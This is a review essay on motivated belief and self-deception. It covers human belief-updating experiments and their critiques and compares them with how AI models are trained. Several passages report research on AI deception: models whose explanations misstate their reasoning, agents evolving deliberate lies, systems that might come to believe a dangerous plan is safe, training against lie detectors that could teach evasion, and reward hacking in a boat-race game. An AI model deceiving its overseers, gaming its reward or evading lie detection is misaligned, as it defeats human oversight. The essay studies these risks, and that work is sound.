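# Motivated belief as learned reward-seeking: human evidence and the comparison with AI training

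## Motivated belief and three processes that could produce it

Motivated belief is belief that a person holds partly because he wants it to be true or gains from holding it, beyond what the evidence supports. For example, a man who spent heavily over the winter gets a letter from his card company and puts it, unopened, in a drawer with two earlier ones. When his sister asks, he tells her that his finances are fine. He sincerely believes this and is planning a holiday on that basis. The real balance would shock him, even though he had good reason to suspect it and put the letters away himself.

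Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, quote Francis Bacon, who complained in 1620 that a mind, once it has settled on a view that pleases it, draws everything else in to support that view. Researchers still disagree about where this tendency comes from. One explanation is that it evolved genetically, because people who believed convenient falsehoods left more descendants than people who didn't. Another is that each person learns it within a lifetime, because the brain's reward system shapes what people conclude, what they look at and what they go on thinking about. Developers now train neural networks by reward too, and this training might be a third process that can produce something similar.

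### Belief, report and honest error

Self-deception is the kind of motivated belief in which the person sincerely holds a false view and avoids or discounts the evidence against it. If the man's balance turns out to be healthy, his belief was motivated, but he hasn't deceived himself. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her business will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan. The loan suggests that she believes what she says, whereas someone who only talked up her prospects might be lying.

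The man could have said the same words to his sister if he were lying or honestly mistaken. He would be lying if he had read the bill and hidden it from her, because a liar asserts what he believes to be false. If the company had sent the bill to an old address, he would be honestly mistaken, because his wishes would have played no part in the error. So a report, meaning what a person or an AI system says it believes, isn't enough on its own to show whether anyone is deceiving himself.

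The traditional philosophical account of self-deception, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), models it on deceiving someone else, which leads to two paradoxes. A deceiver knows the truth and his victim believes the falsehood, so a self-deceiver apparently has to believe both at once. And a plan to fool oneself ought to fail, because the person being fooled knows the plan. The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids both paradoxes by not requiring a plan. On his account, roughly, it is enough that a person acquires a false belief by treating the evidence in a motivationally biased way, while the evidence he has favours the opposite. (Mele later added that the person consciously sees a significant chance of being wrong, and mistakes his own reasoning for proper reasoning.) The encyclopedia's example is Allison, who believes against most of the evidence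 that her daughter has no learning difficulties. Her wish or her anxiety explains how she misreads the signs, and she need never have believed the truth or intended anything. This account suits a discussion of learning much better, since a learning process has no intentions.

Wanting something to be true usually isn't enough to make a person believe it. Mele's explanation is that people guard hardest against the mistakes that would be worst for them. Someone who loves a certain chocolate would rather wrongly believe that no farmers were exploited to produce it than wrongly believe that some were, so he needs little evidence to believe they weren't. Hutmacher and colleagues describe two limits on motivated belief. People want to look objective, even to themselves, so they need some justification for what they believe. They also have to get through daily life, so a man can believe he is solvent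 only until a shop declines his card.

Motive is also hard to tell from expectation. People tend to want what they already believe, and a person who dismisses an unwelcome study may do so only because it conflicts with his other beliefs. Celniker and Ditto tried to separate the two in a 2024 experiment, which Hutmacher and colleagues discuss. Participants stated whether they thought a policy worked and whether they supported it, then judged the methods of a fictitious study, some of them without knowing its results. Both belief and support biased the judgments. This is decent evidence that motive has its own effect, although a sceptic can reply that the participants' stated beliefs already came from what they wanted.

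The same distinctions apply to language models under other names. *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) calls a model truthful when its outputs are true and honest when its outputs match its internal representations of the world. A self-deceived system would be honest without being truthful. One way to look for a mismatch between outputs and internal representations is to use a probe, a simple classifier that reads information, such as whether a statement is true, from the model's internal activity. Another is to ask a question in a neutral setting, take the answer as the model's belief, then apply pressure and see whether the answer changes. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used tests of this second kind, among others, to collect about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families. A check changed roughly a quarter of the labels, which suggests that deception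 is hard to tell from confusion even when you are looking for it.

### Learning to predict and learning from reward

The learned account of motivated belief rests on a small rule. A learner keeps an estimate of some quantity, observes an outcome, and moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × prediction error

The prediction error is the outcome received minus the outcome expected, and the learning rate is the fraction of that error that the learner adds to the old estimate. Suppose a woman expects lunch at a new café to be worth 4 points out of 10, and it turns out to be worth 8. The error is +4. With a learning rate of 0.25, her estimate rises by 1, to 5. If the next lunch is also worth 8, the error is +3 and her estimate rises to 5.75. The steps shrink as her estimate approaches 8. A lunch worse than she expected lowers her estimate in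 the same way, unless her learning rate is higher for good surprises than for bad ones.

The rule works for any quantity, but what the learner learns depends on which one. If the quantity is a fact about the world, such as the chance of rain, the learner learns to predict. The part of a mind or an AI system that does this is its world model, and failed predictions correct it. Hope has no obvious way to bias these predictions, because a forecast that leans towards sunshine makes larger errors than an unbiased one, and learning from those errors reduces the bias.

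In learning from reward, the feedback is how well things turned out for the learner, and it changes how likely the learner is to do the same again. On the learned account, the brain keeps a running estimate of how good or bad a thought or plan is, called its valence, and a thought with higher valence is more likely to continue. Reward is much less informative than a failed prediction because it indicates how good the outcome was without showing the correct answer. It also arrives after a series of acts and thoughts, so the learner must work out which of them the reward should strengthen or weaken, a problem called credit assignment.

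Both kinds of learning happen in the same person, and they can work against each other. The man's world model is capable of getting his finances right, and he would correct his belief if he read the figure in the letter. But opening the letter is an action, so whether he does it depends partly on reward.

### How developers train a language model

A neural network computes its outputs from a very large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Gradient training changes those weights in small steps, each in the direction that improves a score. For every weight, the procedure works out how much the score would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly, and then it moves all the weights a little way uphill:

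new weight = old weight + step size × slope of the score

This looks like the earlier rule, except that the correction changes the machinery that produces the estimates rather than a single estimate. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour in training to gain power later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes that such training therefore can't respond to the advantages of a wholesale redesign, only to improvements it can reach through one tiny change after another. He adds that people have poor intuitions about what tiny changes can reach, and recalls the mistaken argument that eyes could never have evolved.

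A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict text. Its score depends on the probability it gave to the next word or word fragment. If a passage reads "the capital of Australia is Canberra" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 0.3, training adjusts the weights so that this probability would be slightly higher next time. The model thus learns to predict what people write, which isn't always true. Park and colleagues mention language models that repeated the popular belief that cracking one's knuckles may lead to arthritis. A model can pick up such a belief from its training text without any motive, much as a person can pick up errors from a bad encyclopedia.

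Reward training comes later. The model writes answers, a scorer rates them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer may be a person, another model, or an automatic check such as whether a program runs. A simple version compares each score with the average for that question. If a hedged answer gets 4 and a confident one gets 8, the average is 6, so training makes the confident answer (+2) more likely and the hedged one (−2) less likely. The calculation uses only the scores, so truth affects the result only to the extent that the scorer detects and rewards it. Park and colleagues warn that this kind of scoring can favour plausible and convincing answers over honest ones.

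### Believing one's own falsehoods

The best-known evolutionary account of self-deception is that it evolved because it makes people better at deceiving others, as von Hippel and Trivers argued in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (2011). Liars give themselves away through signs such as a higher-pitched voice, vague wording and fidgeting, which the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks lists in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Someone who believes the falsehood has no lie to conceal. Von Hippel and Trivers add that self-deception spares the speaker the mental effort of keeping a story and the truth apart, and that it can soften the punishment if the falsehood is discovered. Inflated beliefs about oneself also let a person show more confidence than the facts warrant, which has social advantages. They explain how one person can be both deceiver and deceived by arguing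 that mental processes can operate separately, so a conscious memory or attitude may differ from an unconscious one.

The process here would be genetic selection, in which inherited traits change across generations because some carriers leave more offspring. For selection to produce motivated belief, people must have differed by inheritance in how readily they came to believe their own useful falsehoods. Their listeners must have been good enough at catching lies for that difference to matter. The benefits of persuading others must also have outweighed the harm from acting on false beliefs, which could be severe for anyone who overestimated his ability in a fight.

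Critics have disputed most of this account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their objections. The available data suggest that people are poor at detecting lies, which would have left less need for self-deception to hide them. Critics also argue that simply disregarding the truth would persuade others just as well, and the speaker would still know the facts. Self-deceivers often deceive only themselves. Van Leeuwen thinks the capacity for self-deception is a by-product of how human minds work in general and was not selected for. In support of the account, Lamba and Nityananda asked students in tutorials to predict their own grades and one another's in a 2014 study, and found that students who overrated themselves were also overrated by their peers. This suggests that overconfidence persuades people, but it is much weaker evidence that the tendency evolved, because a student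 who finds that confidence persuades people could learn the habit in a term.

Hendrycks applies the idea to AI systems under evolutionary pressure. Suppose developers could read a system's beliefs and make sure that it reported them accurately. They could then ask it whether its plans were safe, but a system that honestly believed a dangerous plan was safe would pass the test. Carlsmith similarly argues in *Scheming AIs* that AI systems will probably face closer inspection for lies than people do, and that this pressure could favour systems that actually believe they share their developers' aims, even where they don't.

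Suppose a model represents a claim as false but asserts it anyway because the assertion scores well. A lie detector then flags the mismatch, and training lowers the score. Several changes to the weights would raise the score again. The model could stop making the claim, which is what the developers want. Its internal activity could change so that the detector no longer picks up the mismatch. Or it could come to represent the claim as true, removing the mismatch. The penalty alone doesn't determine which change occurs, and if Carlsmith is right about tiny changes, the outcome depends on which is easiest for training to reach. He recommends that developers keep their lie detectors for testing and not train against them.

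There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Park and colleagues suggest that self-deception may have begun to appear in models whose written reasoning misdescribes how they reach their answers. In one experiment by Turpin and colleagues, a model had to say which of two people, one of them a Black man, was trying to buy drugs. It picked the Black man and cited behaviour such as fidgeting or asking about prices. When the experimenters swapped the two characters' behaviours, the model still picked him and used the new details to explain its choice. Its explanations misrepresented its reasoning, but it is doubtful that this was self-deception in the sense used here, since nothing in the experiment shows that the model held a belief because holding it was rewarded. Park and colleagues also concede that self-deception is hard to distinguish from ordinary error.

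*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports a more direct search, in which language-model agents competed by making bids and evolved under selection. The researchers sorted the agents' private reflections by intent and found mostly deliberate deception, chosen as a way to win. When selection directly favoured deception, the agents went on to refine their lies. When it favoured honesty, one model, Qwen, stopped deceiving in about 90% of cases, but another, Kimi, did so in only 60%. These results are evidence against the idea that selection quickly turns deliberate deception into sincere belief. They don't rule it out, because an agent that sincerely believed its own claims would have no deceptive intent to record in its reflections.

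### Three claims under one name

The idea that motivated belief is learned reward-seeking conflates at least three hypotheses, and the man with the bills would behave differently under each.

One claim is that people learn more from good outcomes than from bad ones. In that case the man opens all his post, but he gradually becomes optimistic because a refund raises his opinion of his finances much more than an equally large charge lowers it. Psychologists look for this as asymmetric updating, a larger change in belief after good news than after equally informative bad news. In the learning rule, this would be a positivity bias, meaning a higher learning rate for better-than-expected outcomes than for worse-than-expected ones.

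A different claim is that people keep some beliefs because they are pleasant to hold. Belief-based utility is the satisfaction or distress that comes from holding a belief, apart from what the belief leads one to do. On this account, the man reads the bill and understands it, but within a week he again believes he's fine, because believing so lets him sleep. The distortion should then grow with the amount of comfort at stake. An equally large surprise about somebody else's bank balance wouldn't produce it.

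Another claim is that reward trains what a person chooses to look at and think about. The man in the original example, who put the letter in a drawer, fits this claim. His world model may process evidence without any bias, but very little evidence reaches it. Putting the letter away brings relief at once, while the late fee comes weeks later, so credit assignment will tend to strengthen the act of putting it away.

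Any of these claims could be false without the others being false. Hutmacher and colleagues report a dispute over whether people update their beliefs in a biased way at all. Some critics regard the asymmetry as a statistical artefact of the experimental designs. Others argue that motives can't affect updating, and that all the bias enters earlier, when people select and weigh information. If the second group is right, the claim about good outcomes is doubtful, but the claim about looking and thinking is unaffected. People sometimes seek out unwelcome information in order to argue with it, though, which complicates that claim. None of the three claims settles what is learned and what is inherited, since a person might be born with a lopsided learning rate and then apply it to everything he learns. Similar biases appear in simple reward-learning tasks that have no bearing on anyone's self-image,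 but Palminteri and Lebreton, who study those tasks, leave open whether the biases share a mechanism with motivated reasoning about politics or health.

"Reward-seeking" is also a misleading word for much of this, because reward can shape behaviour without becoming its goal. Hendrycks retells a story from Paris in 1908, in which a dog received a steak for pulling a drowning child out of the Seine and soon began pushing children in so that it could rescue them. The dog seems to have been after steak. He also describes an AI system that developers trained to score points in a boat-racing game, which learned to circle through the same three targets and never finished the course. Reward shaped that behaviour too, but this doesn't show that anything in the system aimed at points. Carlsmith makes the same distinction for language models. A model that developers reward for solving mathematics problems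 might come to care about solving the problem in front of it or about the reward, and the two could look alike in training. The man with the drawer may not be seeking comfort either. Relief has followed often enough that he now reaches for the drawer without much thought.

Gradient training shapes a system by its results, whatever the system ends up wanting. It changes a single network step by step, as learning changes a single brain, but it also rewrites the mechanisms that form the network's beliefs, which seems more like what selection does to a species. If a language model came to believe whatever had earned it approval, would it be closer to the man with the unopened bills or to the evolved deceiver von Hippel and Trivers described?

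## Estimating one's own risk of misfortune before and after hearing the statistics

The man with the unopened bills never saw the figures, so we can't tell from his case how they would have changed his beliefs. In the laboratory, psychologists can show people a figure and measure how much their beliefs change. If people learn more from good news than from bad, they should change their estimates more when a statistic is better than they expected than when it is worse by the same amount.

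### The life-event update task

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, devised the version of this test that later researchers have copied and disputed. Participants lay in a brain scanner and considered 80 misfortunes, such as robbery and Alzheimer's disease. They imagined each event for four seconds, estimated the chance that it would happen to them, and then saw the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances. After 40 events, they estimated their risk of the same 40 again, then repeated the whole procedure with the other 40.

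The estimation error is the gap between the first estimate and the statistic, and the update is the change from the first estimate to the second. Suppose a participant puts her risk of cancer at 40%, hears that the average is 30%, and later says 33%. This is good news, and she has moved 7 of the 10 points toward the average. She also puts her risk of robbery at 20%, hears that the average is 30%, and later says 23%. This is bad news, and she has moved only 3 of the 10 points. In the learning rule, her learning rate is 0.7 for good news and 0.3 for bad.

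If her true risk is 30% in both cases, each new estimate is more accurate than the old one, but their average has fallen from the correct 30% to 28%, which is too optimistic. Someone who kept learning this way from a mix of good and bad news would come to underestimate their risks, even though every statistic they heard was accurate.

The real results were close to this example. For each of the 19 participants, the researchers calculated how many points the update grew for each extra point of error, which is roughly a learning rate. This rate averaged 0.72 after good news and 0.33 after bad, and it was higher after good news in all 19. The update itself was also larger after good news in 15 of them.

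Sharot, Korn and Dolan ruled out several alternative explanations. Participants remembered the bad statistics as well as the good ones, so they hadn't forgotten the bad news. On half the trials they estimated the chance that the event would not happen, so a general preference for low numbers couldn't produce the result. Brain scans also showed that activity in a region of the right frontal cortex tracked the size of bad-news errors, but more weakly in people who scored high on an optimism questionnaire. The researchers suggested that a wish for the most rewarding outlook dampens the error signal. But this comparison involved 11 optimists and 8 others, which is very few people as evidence for a mechanism. The researchers also didn't know whether the asymmetry would appear when people experience outcomes instead of reading about them, which choice tasks test.

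### How far a rational person would move

A rational participant may change her estimate by different amounts after good and bad news, because the statistic describes the average person and she may have good reason to think she is different. Someone who doesn't own a car, for example, can ignore the average risk of car theft. To judge whether an update is biased, a researcher needs to know what the participant believed about the average person's risk as well as her own.

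Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, the main critique of the task, built a benchmark of this kind from Bayes' rule, the rule of probability for combining what one already believes with new evidence. It works with odds, meaning the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

likelihood ratio = odds of her own risk ÷ odds of the average risk, as she first estimates them

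ideal new odds = odds of the true average risk × likelihood ratio

Suppose a woman thinks the average person has a 40% chance of being burgled (odds of 0.67) but puts her own chance at 25% (odds of 0.33) because she has a noisy dog. Her likelihood ratio is 0.5, meaning she believes the dog halves the odds. She then hears that the true average is 30% (odds of 0.43). Half of those odds is 0.21, or a probability of about 18%, so a rational person in her position would lower her estimate by about 7 points.

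Kuzmanovic and Rigoux (2017), in *Valence-Dependent Belief Updating*, compared real updates with this benchmark. For each of 80 misfortunes, their 27 participants estimated the average risk and then their own, saw a statistic, and estimated their own risk again. All the numbers stayed on the screen, so participants didn't have to remember them. Unknown to the participants, the researchers had invented the statistics. This let the researchers assign events to good or bad news at random and keep the errors about the same size for both, between 13 and 14 points on average.

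| | After good news | After bad news |
|---|---|---|
| Actual update (points) | 7.53 | 6.45 |
| Ideal Bayesian update (points) | 11.04 | 11.97 |
| Learning rate in the best-fitting model | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Participants changed their estimates by about one point more after good news than after bad news, a modest difference. But rational participants with the same starting beliefs would have changed theirs more after bad news. The participants underreacted to both kinds of news, falling short of this benchmark by 3.5 points after good news and by 5.5 after bad news. Psychologists call this general underreaction conservatism, and *A descriptive Bayesian account of optimism in belief revision* also reports that it is widespread.

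Kuzmanovic and Rigoux then fitted several models to the updates. A Bayesian model that allowed different responses to good and bad news did better than one that didn't, and a model borrowed from reward learning did better still:

update = learning rate × estimation error × (1 − relative personal knowledge)

The error is the gap between the statistic and the participant's estimate of the average. Relative personal knowledge runs from 0, for someone who thinks she is average, to 1, for someone who thinks she is as far from average as the scale allows. The woman with the dog put her own risk 15 points below her estimate of the average, and the scale allowed at most 39, so her value is 0.38. With the learning rates in the table, the model predicts that she will change the estimate of her own risk by 5 points if the statistic is 10 points better than she thought, and by just over 4 if it is 10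 points worse.

Kuzmanovic and Rigoux warn that this model's better fit doesn't make reward learning the better explanation of how people update. A fuller Bayesian model would require data on how sure people were of each estimate, which the study didn't collect. Participants also didn't win or lose anything, and the "prediction error" is only the difference between two percentages.

Another concern is that the statistics were invented, and about 60% of participants said some of them looked odd. The bad-news figures averaged 59%, which is high for events like cancer and car theft, so participants may have had a legitimate reason to discount them. Randomly assigning events doesn't remove this problem, because an inflated figure can be hard to believe for any event.

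### The size of the effect, and whose misfortunes produce it

Early studies of the task suggested a large effect. Kappes, Faber and colleagues (2018) estimated the average in earlier work at d = 0.9 when planning the experiments in *Concern for Others Leads to Vicarious Optimism*, where d is the difference between good and bad news in standard deviations. The one-point gap that Kuzmanovic and Rigoux found is about half as large.

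*Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025) found a much smaller bias. The researchers asked 604 people in Germany how likely various harmful consequences of climate change were, showed them the scientific projections, and asked again. The bias toward good news was d = 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). About 47% of participants changed their estimates more after good news, and 33% changed them more after bad news. In a previous study of 109 people, the same researchers had found no significant bias in either direction.

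The effect for cancer or burglary may be larger than 0.16. Climate change is a shared problem, and Kube and colleagues suspect that the sense of threat around it reduces the bias. They also used only the first ten trials from each person, because they showed everyone a video halfway through, and having so few trials makes the scores noisier, which lowers d. Still, an effect that takes hundreds of people to detect reliably is much weaker than one that appears in all 19 participants.

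The climate study also asked about people's later behaviour, which matters because a participant might type an agreeable estimate without believing it. People who leaned towards good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour four weeks later, after adjusting for their earlier behaviour. The asymmetry explained only about 1% of the differences between people, and the behaviour was self-reported, so this is weak evidence that the estimates express real beliefs.

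The asymmetry between good and bad news also seems to depend on whose misfortune people are estimating. Kappes and colleagues had 68 people do the task once for themselves and once for a friend they named. Across both versions, the learning rate was 0.55 for good news and 0.36 for bad, and the asymmetry was about as large for the friend as for the participant. In a later experiment, 285 people did the task for two strangers. One had supposedly offered all of a £20 payment to spare someone electric shocks, and the other had offered £1.96. The gap between the good-news and bad-news learning rates was 0.26 for the generous stranger and 0.07 for the stingy one.

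This is some of the best evidence that a motive is involved. A flaw in the scale or in the choice of events should affect estimates for both strangers equally. The researchers also told participants that the two had the same health and intelligence, so there was no obvious reason to think that one was safer. A critic could reply that people may expect a kind person to have less trouble with divorce or fights, and that participants estimated only the stranger's risk, not the average risk. That might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

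If the motive is real, it isn't purely selfish. Participants gain nothing from a statistic about someone else's luggage or health, yet they accept good news more readily when they like the person it concerns. This fits the idea that some conclusions are simply more pleasant to reach.

### Raising dopamine with L-DOPA

Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain, and many researchers think it signals prediction errors. The neurons that release it fire more when an outcome is better than expected and briefly fire less than normal when it is worse. L-DOPA, a drug for Parkinson's disease, raises dopamine levels. If the brain's reward system shapes how people revise their beliefs, the drug might change the asymmetry.

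In a double-blind study, *How Dopamine Enhances an Optimism Bias in Humans*, Sharot, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2012) had 21 healthy volunteers estimate their own risks before and after hearing the statistics. Each volunteer did the task twice, a week apart and with different events, once after taking L-DOPA and once after a placebo. On L-DOPA, 76% of them revised their estimates less after bad news than they had on placebo. Their revisions after good news were about the same size on both days. Forgetting can't explain the difference, because L-DOPA if anything improved memory for the statistics. Another 19 people took citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, and their updates didn't change, although the researchers hadn't checked that the dose was high enough.

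Their tentative explanation is that bad news normally causes a dip in dopamine, which leads people to learn to lower their expectations. Extra dopamine would fill in the dip and prevent this learning. Similarly, patients with Parkinson's disease learn less well from unwanted outcomes when they take drugs that raise dopamine.

The experiment is valuable because it intervened on a chemical central to reward learning. Each person did the task on both days, which guards against the objection that the task itself produces the optimism, since a fixed flaw in the task would have affected both days. The sample was small, but the result is decent evidence that the chemical also affects how people take in a statistic about their own future.

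The drug experiment doesn't show that participants found hopeful beliefs rewarding, or that past rewards had taught them to discount bad news. A drug taken two hours earlier can change how people process a figure, but that doesn't reveal how they came to process figures that way. Nobody measured the supposed dips in dopamine, and dopamine also affects memory and other kinds of thinking. Sharot and colleagues add that the drug may weaken learning from bad outcomes in general, in which case beliefs about the future would be one example.

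Other L-DOPA experiments complicate this account. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, Sharot, Shiner and colleagues (2009) found that people who imagined pleasant events under the drug later expected more enjoyment from them, so L-DOPA can raise expectations even when there is no bad news to ignore. *A selective effect of dopamine on information-seeking* found that people on placebo paid more for information as possible gains grew but not as possible losses grew, while people on L-DOPA paid more in both cases. Their greater interest in hearing about large losses is hard to explain if dopamine simply favours comfortable conclusions.

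### How people without a bias could look optimistic

Shah and colleagues argue that the task can produce the asymmetry without any motive. Suppose the woman with the dog has a neighbour who also owns a dog and also thinks it halves the odds of burglary, but who believes the average risk is only 20%, which puts his own at 11%. Both hear that the true average is 30%, and by Bayes' rule both should now put their own risk at 18%. Her estimate falls by 7.4 percentage points and his rises by 6.5. The good news produces the larger update even though both have reasoned correctly and wishful thinking has played no part.

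The original scoring could make this worse. Sharot, Korn and Dolan asked participants to estimate only their own risk, and counted a statistic as bad news if it was higher than that estimate. The woman put her own risk of burglary at 25% and heard that the average was 30%, so she would count as having received bad news. But she had expected the average to be 40%, so for her the news was good, and she rightly lowers her estimate. The experimenter would wrongly record her as lowering it in response to bad news.

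Adam Harris, one of the critics, told Vice that an unbiased computer program given the same kind of numbers would look pessimistic if they were the chances of a desirable event, such as living to 90. Lowering an estimate a lot looks optimistic when the event is burglary but pessimistic when it is long life. Desirable events therefore offer a test. If people are really optimistic, they should move their estimates of these events further up than down. If the asymmetry comes from the numbers, they should still move them further down than up. *Toward a Neurobiology of Unrealistic Optimism*, a commentary on the L-DOPA study, had already warned against relying on negative events alone.

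When Shah and colleagues included positive events, people changed their estimates more after bad news, as the numerical explanation predicts. Across their five experiments, they found no evidence of optimistic updating. They concluded that every available method of analysis has important weaknesses and that a robust test doesn't yet exist. They reject the claim that people are optimistic in general, but Punit Shah told Medical Xpress (2016) that there is ample evidence of optimism in particular situations, and gave England football fans as an example.

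Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, took the argument further by using events that people don't mind either way, so they have no reason for wishful thinking. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in all, they still found what looked like biased updating. The results also varied across samples and analyses in ways they couldn't interpret. If the task produces an asymmetry even for neutral events, then finding one for cancer doesn't show that wishful thinking caused it.

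Some of the same critics have also challenged an older measure of optimism, in which people rate misfortunes as less likely to happen to them than to the average person. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017) controlled for statistical artefacts in five studies and found no remaining optimism. In two of the studies, people overestimated the chance of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones, the opposite of what wishful thinking would produce.

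### How well the replies meet these objections

*Optimistic update bias holds firm* (Garrett and Sharot, 2017) answered the 2016 critique point by point. Garrett and Sharot accept that a task which asks only about a person's own risk can misclassify some of the news. But two earlier studies had also asked participants about the average risk and sorted the trials accordingly, and both still found the asymmetry. One of them, *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), also found that people update their beliefs about the average person's risk asymmetrically, and that their prior beliefs are enough to explain this. Garrett and Sharot therefore agree that an asymmetry can appear without a motive, but they deny that this is what happens when people think about themselves. Their argument on misclassification is stronger than the critics', since Kuzmanovic and Rigoux also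 sorted the news by the estimated average and still found a difference.

The reply on Bayesian updating is partly convincing. In the critics' simulation, 93% of the simulated people had likelihood ratios below 1, as if nearly everyone thought they were safer than average, and the mean ratio was 0.70. Garrett and Sharot found a mean of 1.12 in real data from 32 participants, and the artificial asymmetry disappears when the ratio is near 1. But the mean ratio is a poor guide, because ratios of 0.5 and 2 balance each other and yet average 1.25. Kuzmanovic and Rigoux's participants had a mean ratio of about 1.5 and still put their own risk six or seven points below the average person's. Both teams also compared each person with the benchmark for that person's own beliefs, which is a much better test, and in both data sets people departed further from the benchmark after bad news than after good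 news.

The dispute over positive events is about which events the experimenters chose. Reliable statistics exist for robbery and lung cancer but not for most pleasant things. According to Garrett and Sharot, the critics made up figures for events such as ever receiving a present, for which a sensible first estimate is close to 100% and leaves almost no room for an increase. Most of the probabilities the critics used were also low. If the true figure is 20%, a person can guess 80 points too high but only 20 points too low. Larger errors lead to larger updates, so people will lower their estimates more than they raise them, whatever they want to be true.

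Garrett and Sharot checked this with simulated participants who guessed at random and then moved a random distance towards the statistic. With the critics' probabilities, these participants looked optimistic about bad events and pessimistic about good ones in all 1,000 runs. With probabilities centred on the middle of the scale, a difference appeared in about 5% of runs, the rate expected by chance.

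They then ran a new experiment with centred probabilities. To get real frequencies, they surveyed 227 people about what had happened to them in the past four weeks, from laughing at a joke to arguing with a relative. Another 142 people estimated the chance of each of 54 such events in the coming month. For negative events, good news shifted estimates by 10.7 points and bad news by 6.6. For positive events, the figures were 8.7 and 7.8. Estimates shifted more after good news in both cases, which meant moving down for negative events and up for positive ones, so a general tendency to lower estimates can't explain the result.

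The gap was over four times as large for negative events, though. A remaining numerical effect that increased optimism about bad events and reduced it for good ones could explain this, but the two gaps didn't differ significantly once the researchers controlled for errors and memory. This experiment also asked participants only about their own chances, so the misclassification objection still applies.

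None of this work dealt with neutral events, which were studied later. Garrett and Sharot (2023), in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events*, reanalysed the data of Burton and colleagues and added a fourth experiment that the pooled analysis had left out, bringing the total to 500 people. Three of four analyses then narrowly missed statistical significance, with p-values of 0.06 and 0.07 against the usual cutoff of 0.05. The remaining analysis still showed an asymmetry, so it is a stretch to conclude that there was no bias.

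Garrett and Sharot's new experiment, which they ran to refute Burton and colleagues, is stronger evidence. One hundred people estimated the chance of events such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks, again with centred probabilities. The main analyses showed no difference between upward and downward moves in the estimates, but two of the other measures showed larger moves upwards and one showed larger moves downwards. So even in these data the result depends on the method, as Burton and colleagues had complained.

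An experiment that met all the objections would ask participants to estimate the average risk as well as their own, mix good, bad and neutral events, centre the probabilities, and fix a single analysis in advance. It could still find an artefact in the original task, but an artefact would less easily explain why people discount bad news less when it is about a stranger they dislike, or more after taking L-DOPA.

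## News about one's own ability and news about money

The life-event task is hard to interpret because nobody knows exactly how much participants should change their estimates after hearing a statistic, and critics argue that the task itself creates the asymmetry. Economists therefore built experiments in which they can calculate the correct change. They ask people about something that is either true or false, such as whether they scored in the top half on a test, and then give them hints of known accuracy. They can also pay people for accurate beliefs, which is hard to do when the question is about a disease that may appear in thirty years.

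### Calculating the correct update

Suppose a student thinks there is a 50% chance that she scored in the top half, and the experimenter gives her a hint that is right two times in three. Of 600 students in her position, 300 are in the top half, and 200 of those hear that they are. Of the 300 in the bottom half, 100 wrongly hear that they are in the top half. The good news is therefore true for 200 of the 300 students who hear it, so she should put her chance at 67% after good news. By the same reasoning, she should put it at 33% after bad news.

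A good hint doubles her odds of being in the top half, and a bad hint halves them, so one of each takes her back to 50%. If she gave good hints full weight and bad hints only half weight, she would finish at 59%. After ten hints of each kind, she would be 97% sure she was in the top half, although the evidence would still support only 50%.

To estimate such weights, experimenters fit a version of Bayes' rule with room for error:

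after good news: log(new odds) = a × log(old odds) + g × log 2

after bad news: log(new odds) = a × log(old odds) − b × log 2

The 2 is there because the hint is twice as likely to be right as wrong. If a, g and b all equal 1, the person follows Bayes' rule. If g is larger than b, she responds more strongly to good news than to bad. If both are below 1, she underreacts to both kinds of news.

A common method of paying for accuracy gives people a reason to report what they believe. The student states the probability that she is in the top half, and the computer picks a number between 0 and 100 at random. If the number is at least as high as hers, she gets a lottery with that percentage chance of a prize. If it is lower, she wins the prize only if she is in the top half. Suppose she believes 60% but says 80%, and the computer picks 70. The prize now depends on her rank, which she thinks gives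 her a 60% chance, when an honest answer would have given her a 70% chance.

### Feedback about intelligence and looks

In *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, Eil and Rao (2011) gave people feedback about how they ranked against others in intelligence and looks. There were ten possible ranks, and each piece of feedback was one of two possible messages. After good news, participants followed Bayes' rule fairly closely. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, their new beliefs were much harder to predict, and they became averse to learning more. In a neutral control task, the direction of the feedback made no difference.

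A lower learning rate for bad news would make updates smaller but leave them orderly. The erratic responses and the reluctance to get further information seem more like attempts to avoid the subject. The effect may also be narrower than the paper's summary suggests. *Belief updating* (Barron, 2021) reports that the good-news asymmetry appeared for looks but not for intelligence.

In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius, Niederle and colleagues (2022) asked people how likely they were to be in the top half on an intelligence test, then gave them hints that were right three times in four. Someone who starts at 50% should go to 75% after a good hint and to 25% after a bad one. Participants changed their estimates too little in both directions, and they gave substantially more weight to good hints than to bad ones. Some of them later did the same task about a robot's performance, and both biases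 shrank.

Their experiments also suggest that people believe what they report. When feedback changed participants' confidence, it also changed whether they chose to enter a competition, by about as much for the more biased participants as for the less biased. So the more biased participants apparently acted on their inflated beliefs without privately correcting for them.

### Dice, urns and an $80 prize

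The robot comparison suggests that self-image is responsible, but it is only one result. Coutts (2018), in *Good news and bad news are still news*, tested a wider range of topics on 326 students at New York University. The students took a short maths and English quiz and later estimated the chance that they had scored in the top 15%, though some estimated an anonymous partner's chance instead. The students also estimated the chance that they had correctly guessed the temperature in New York on a past day, and the chances of two dice results that each had a probability of about 11%.

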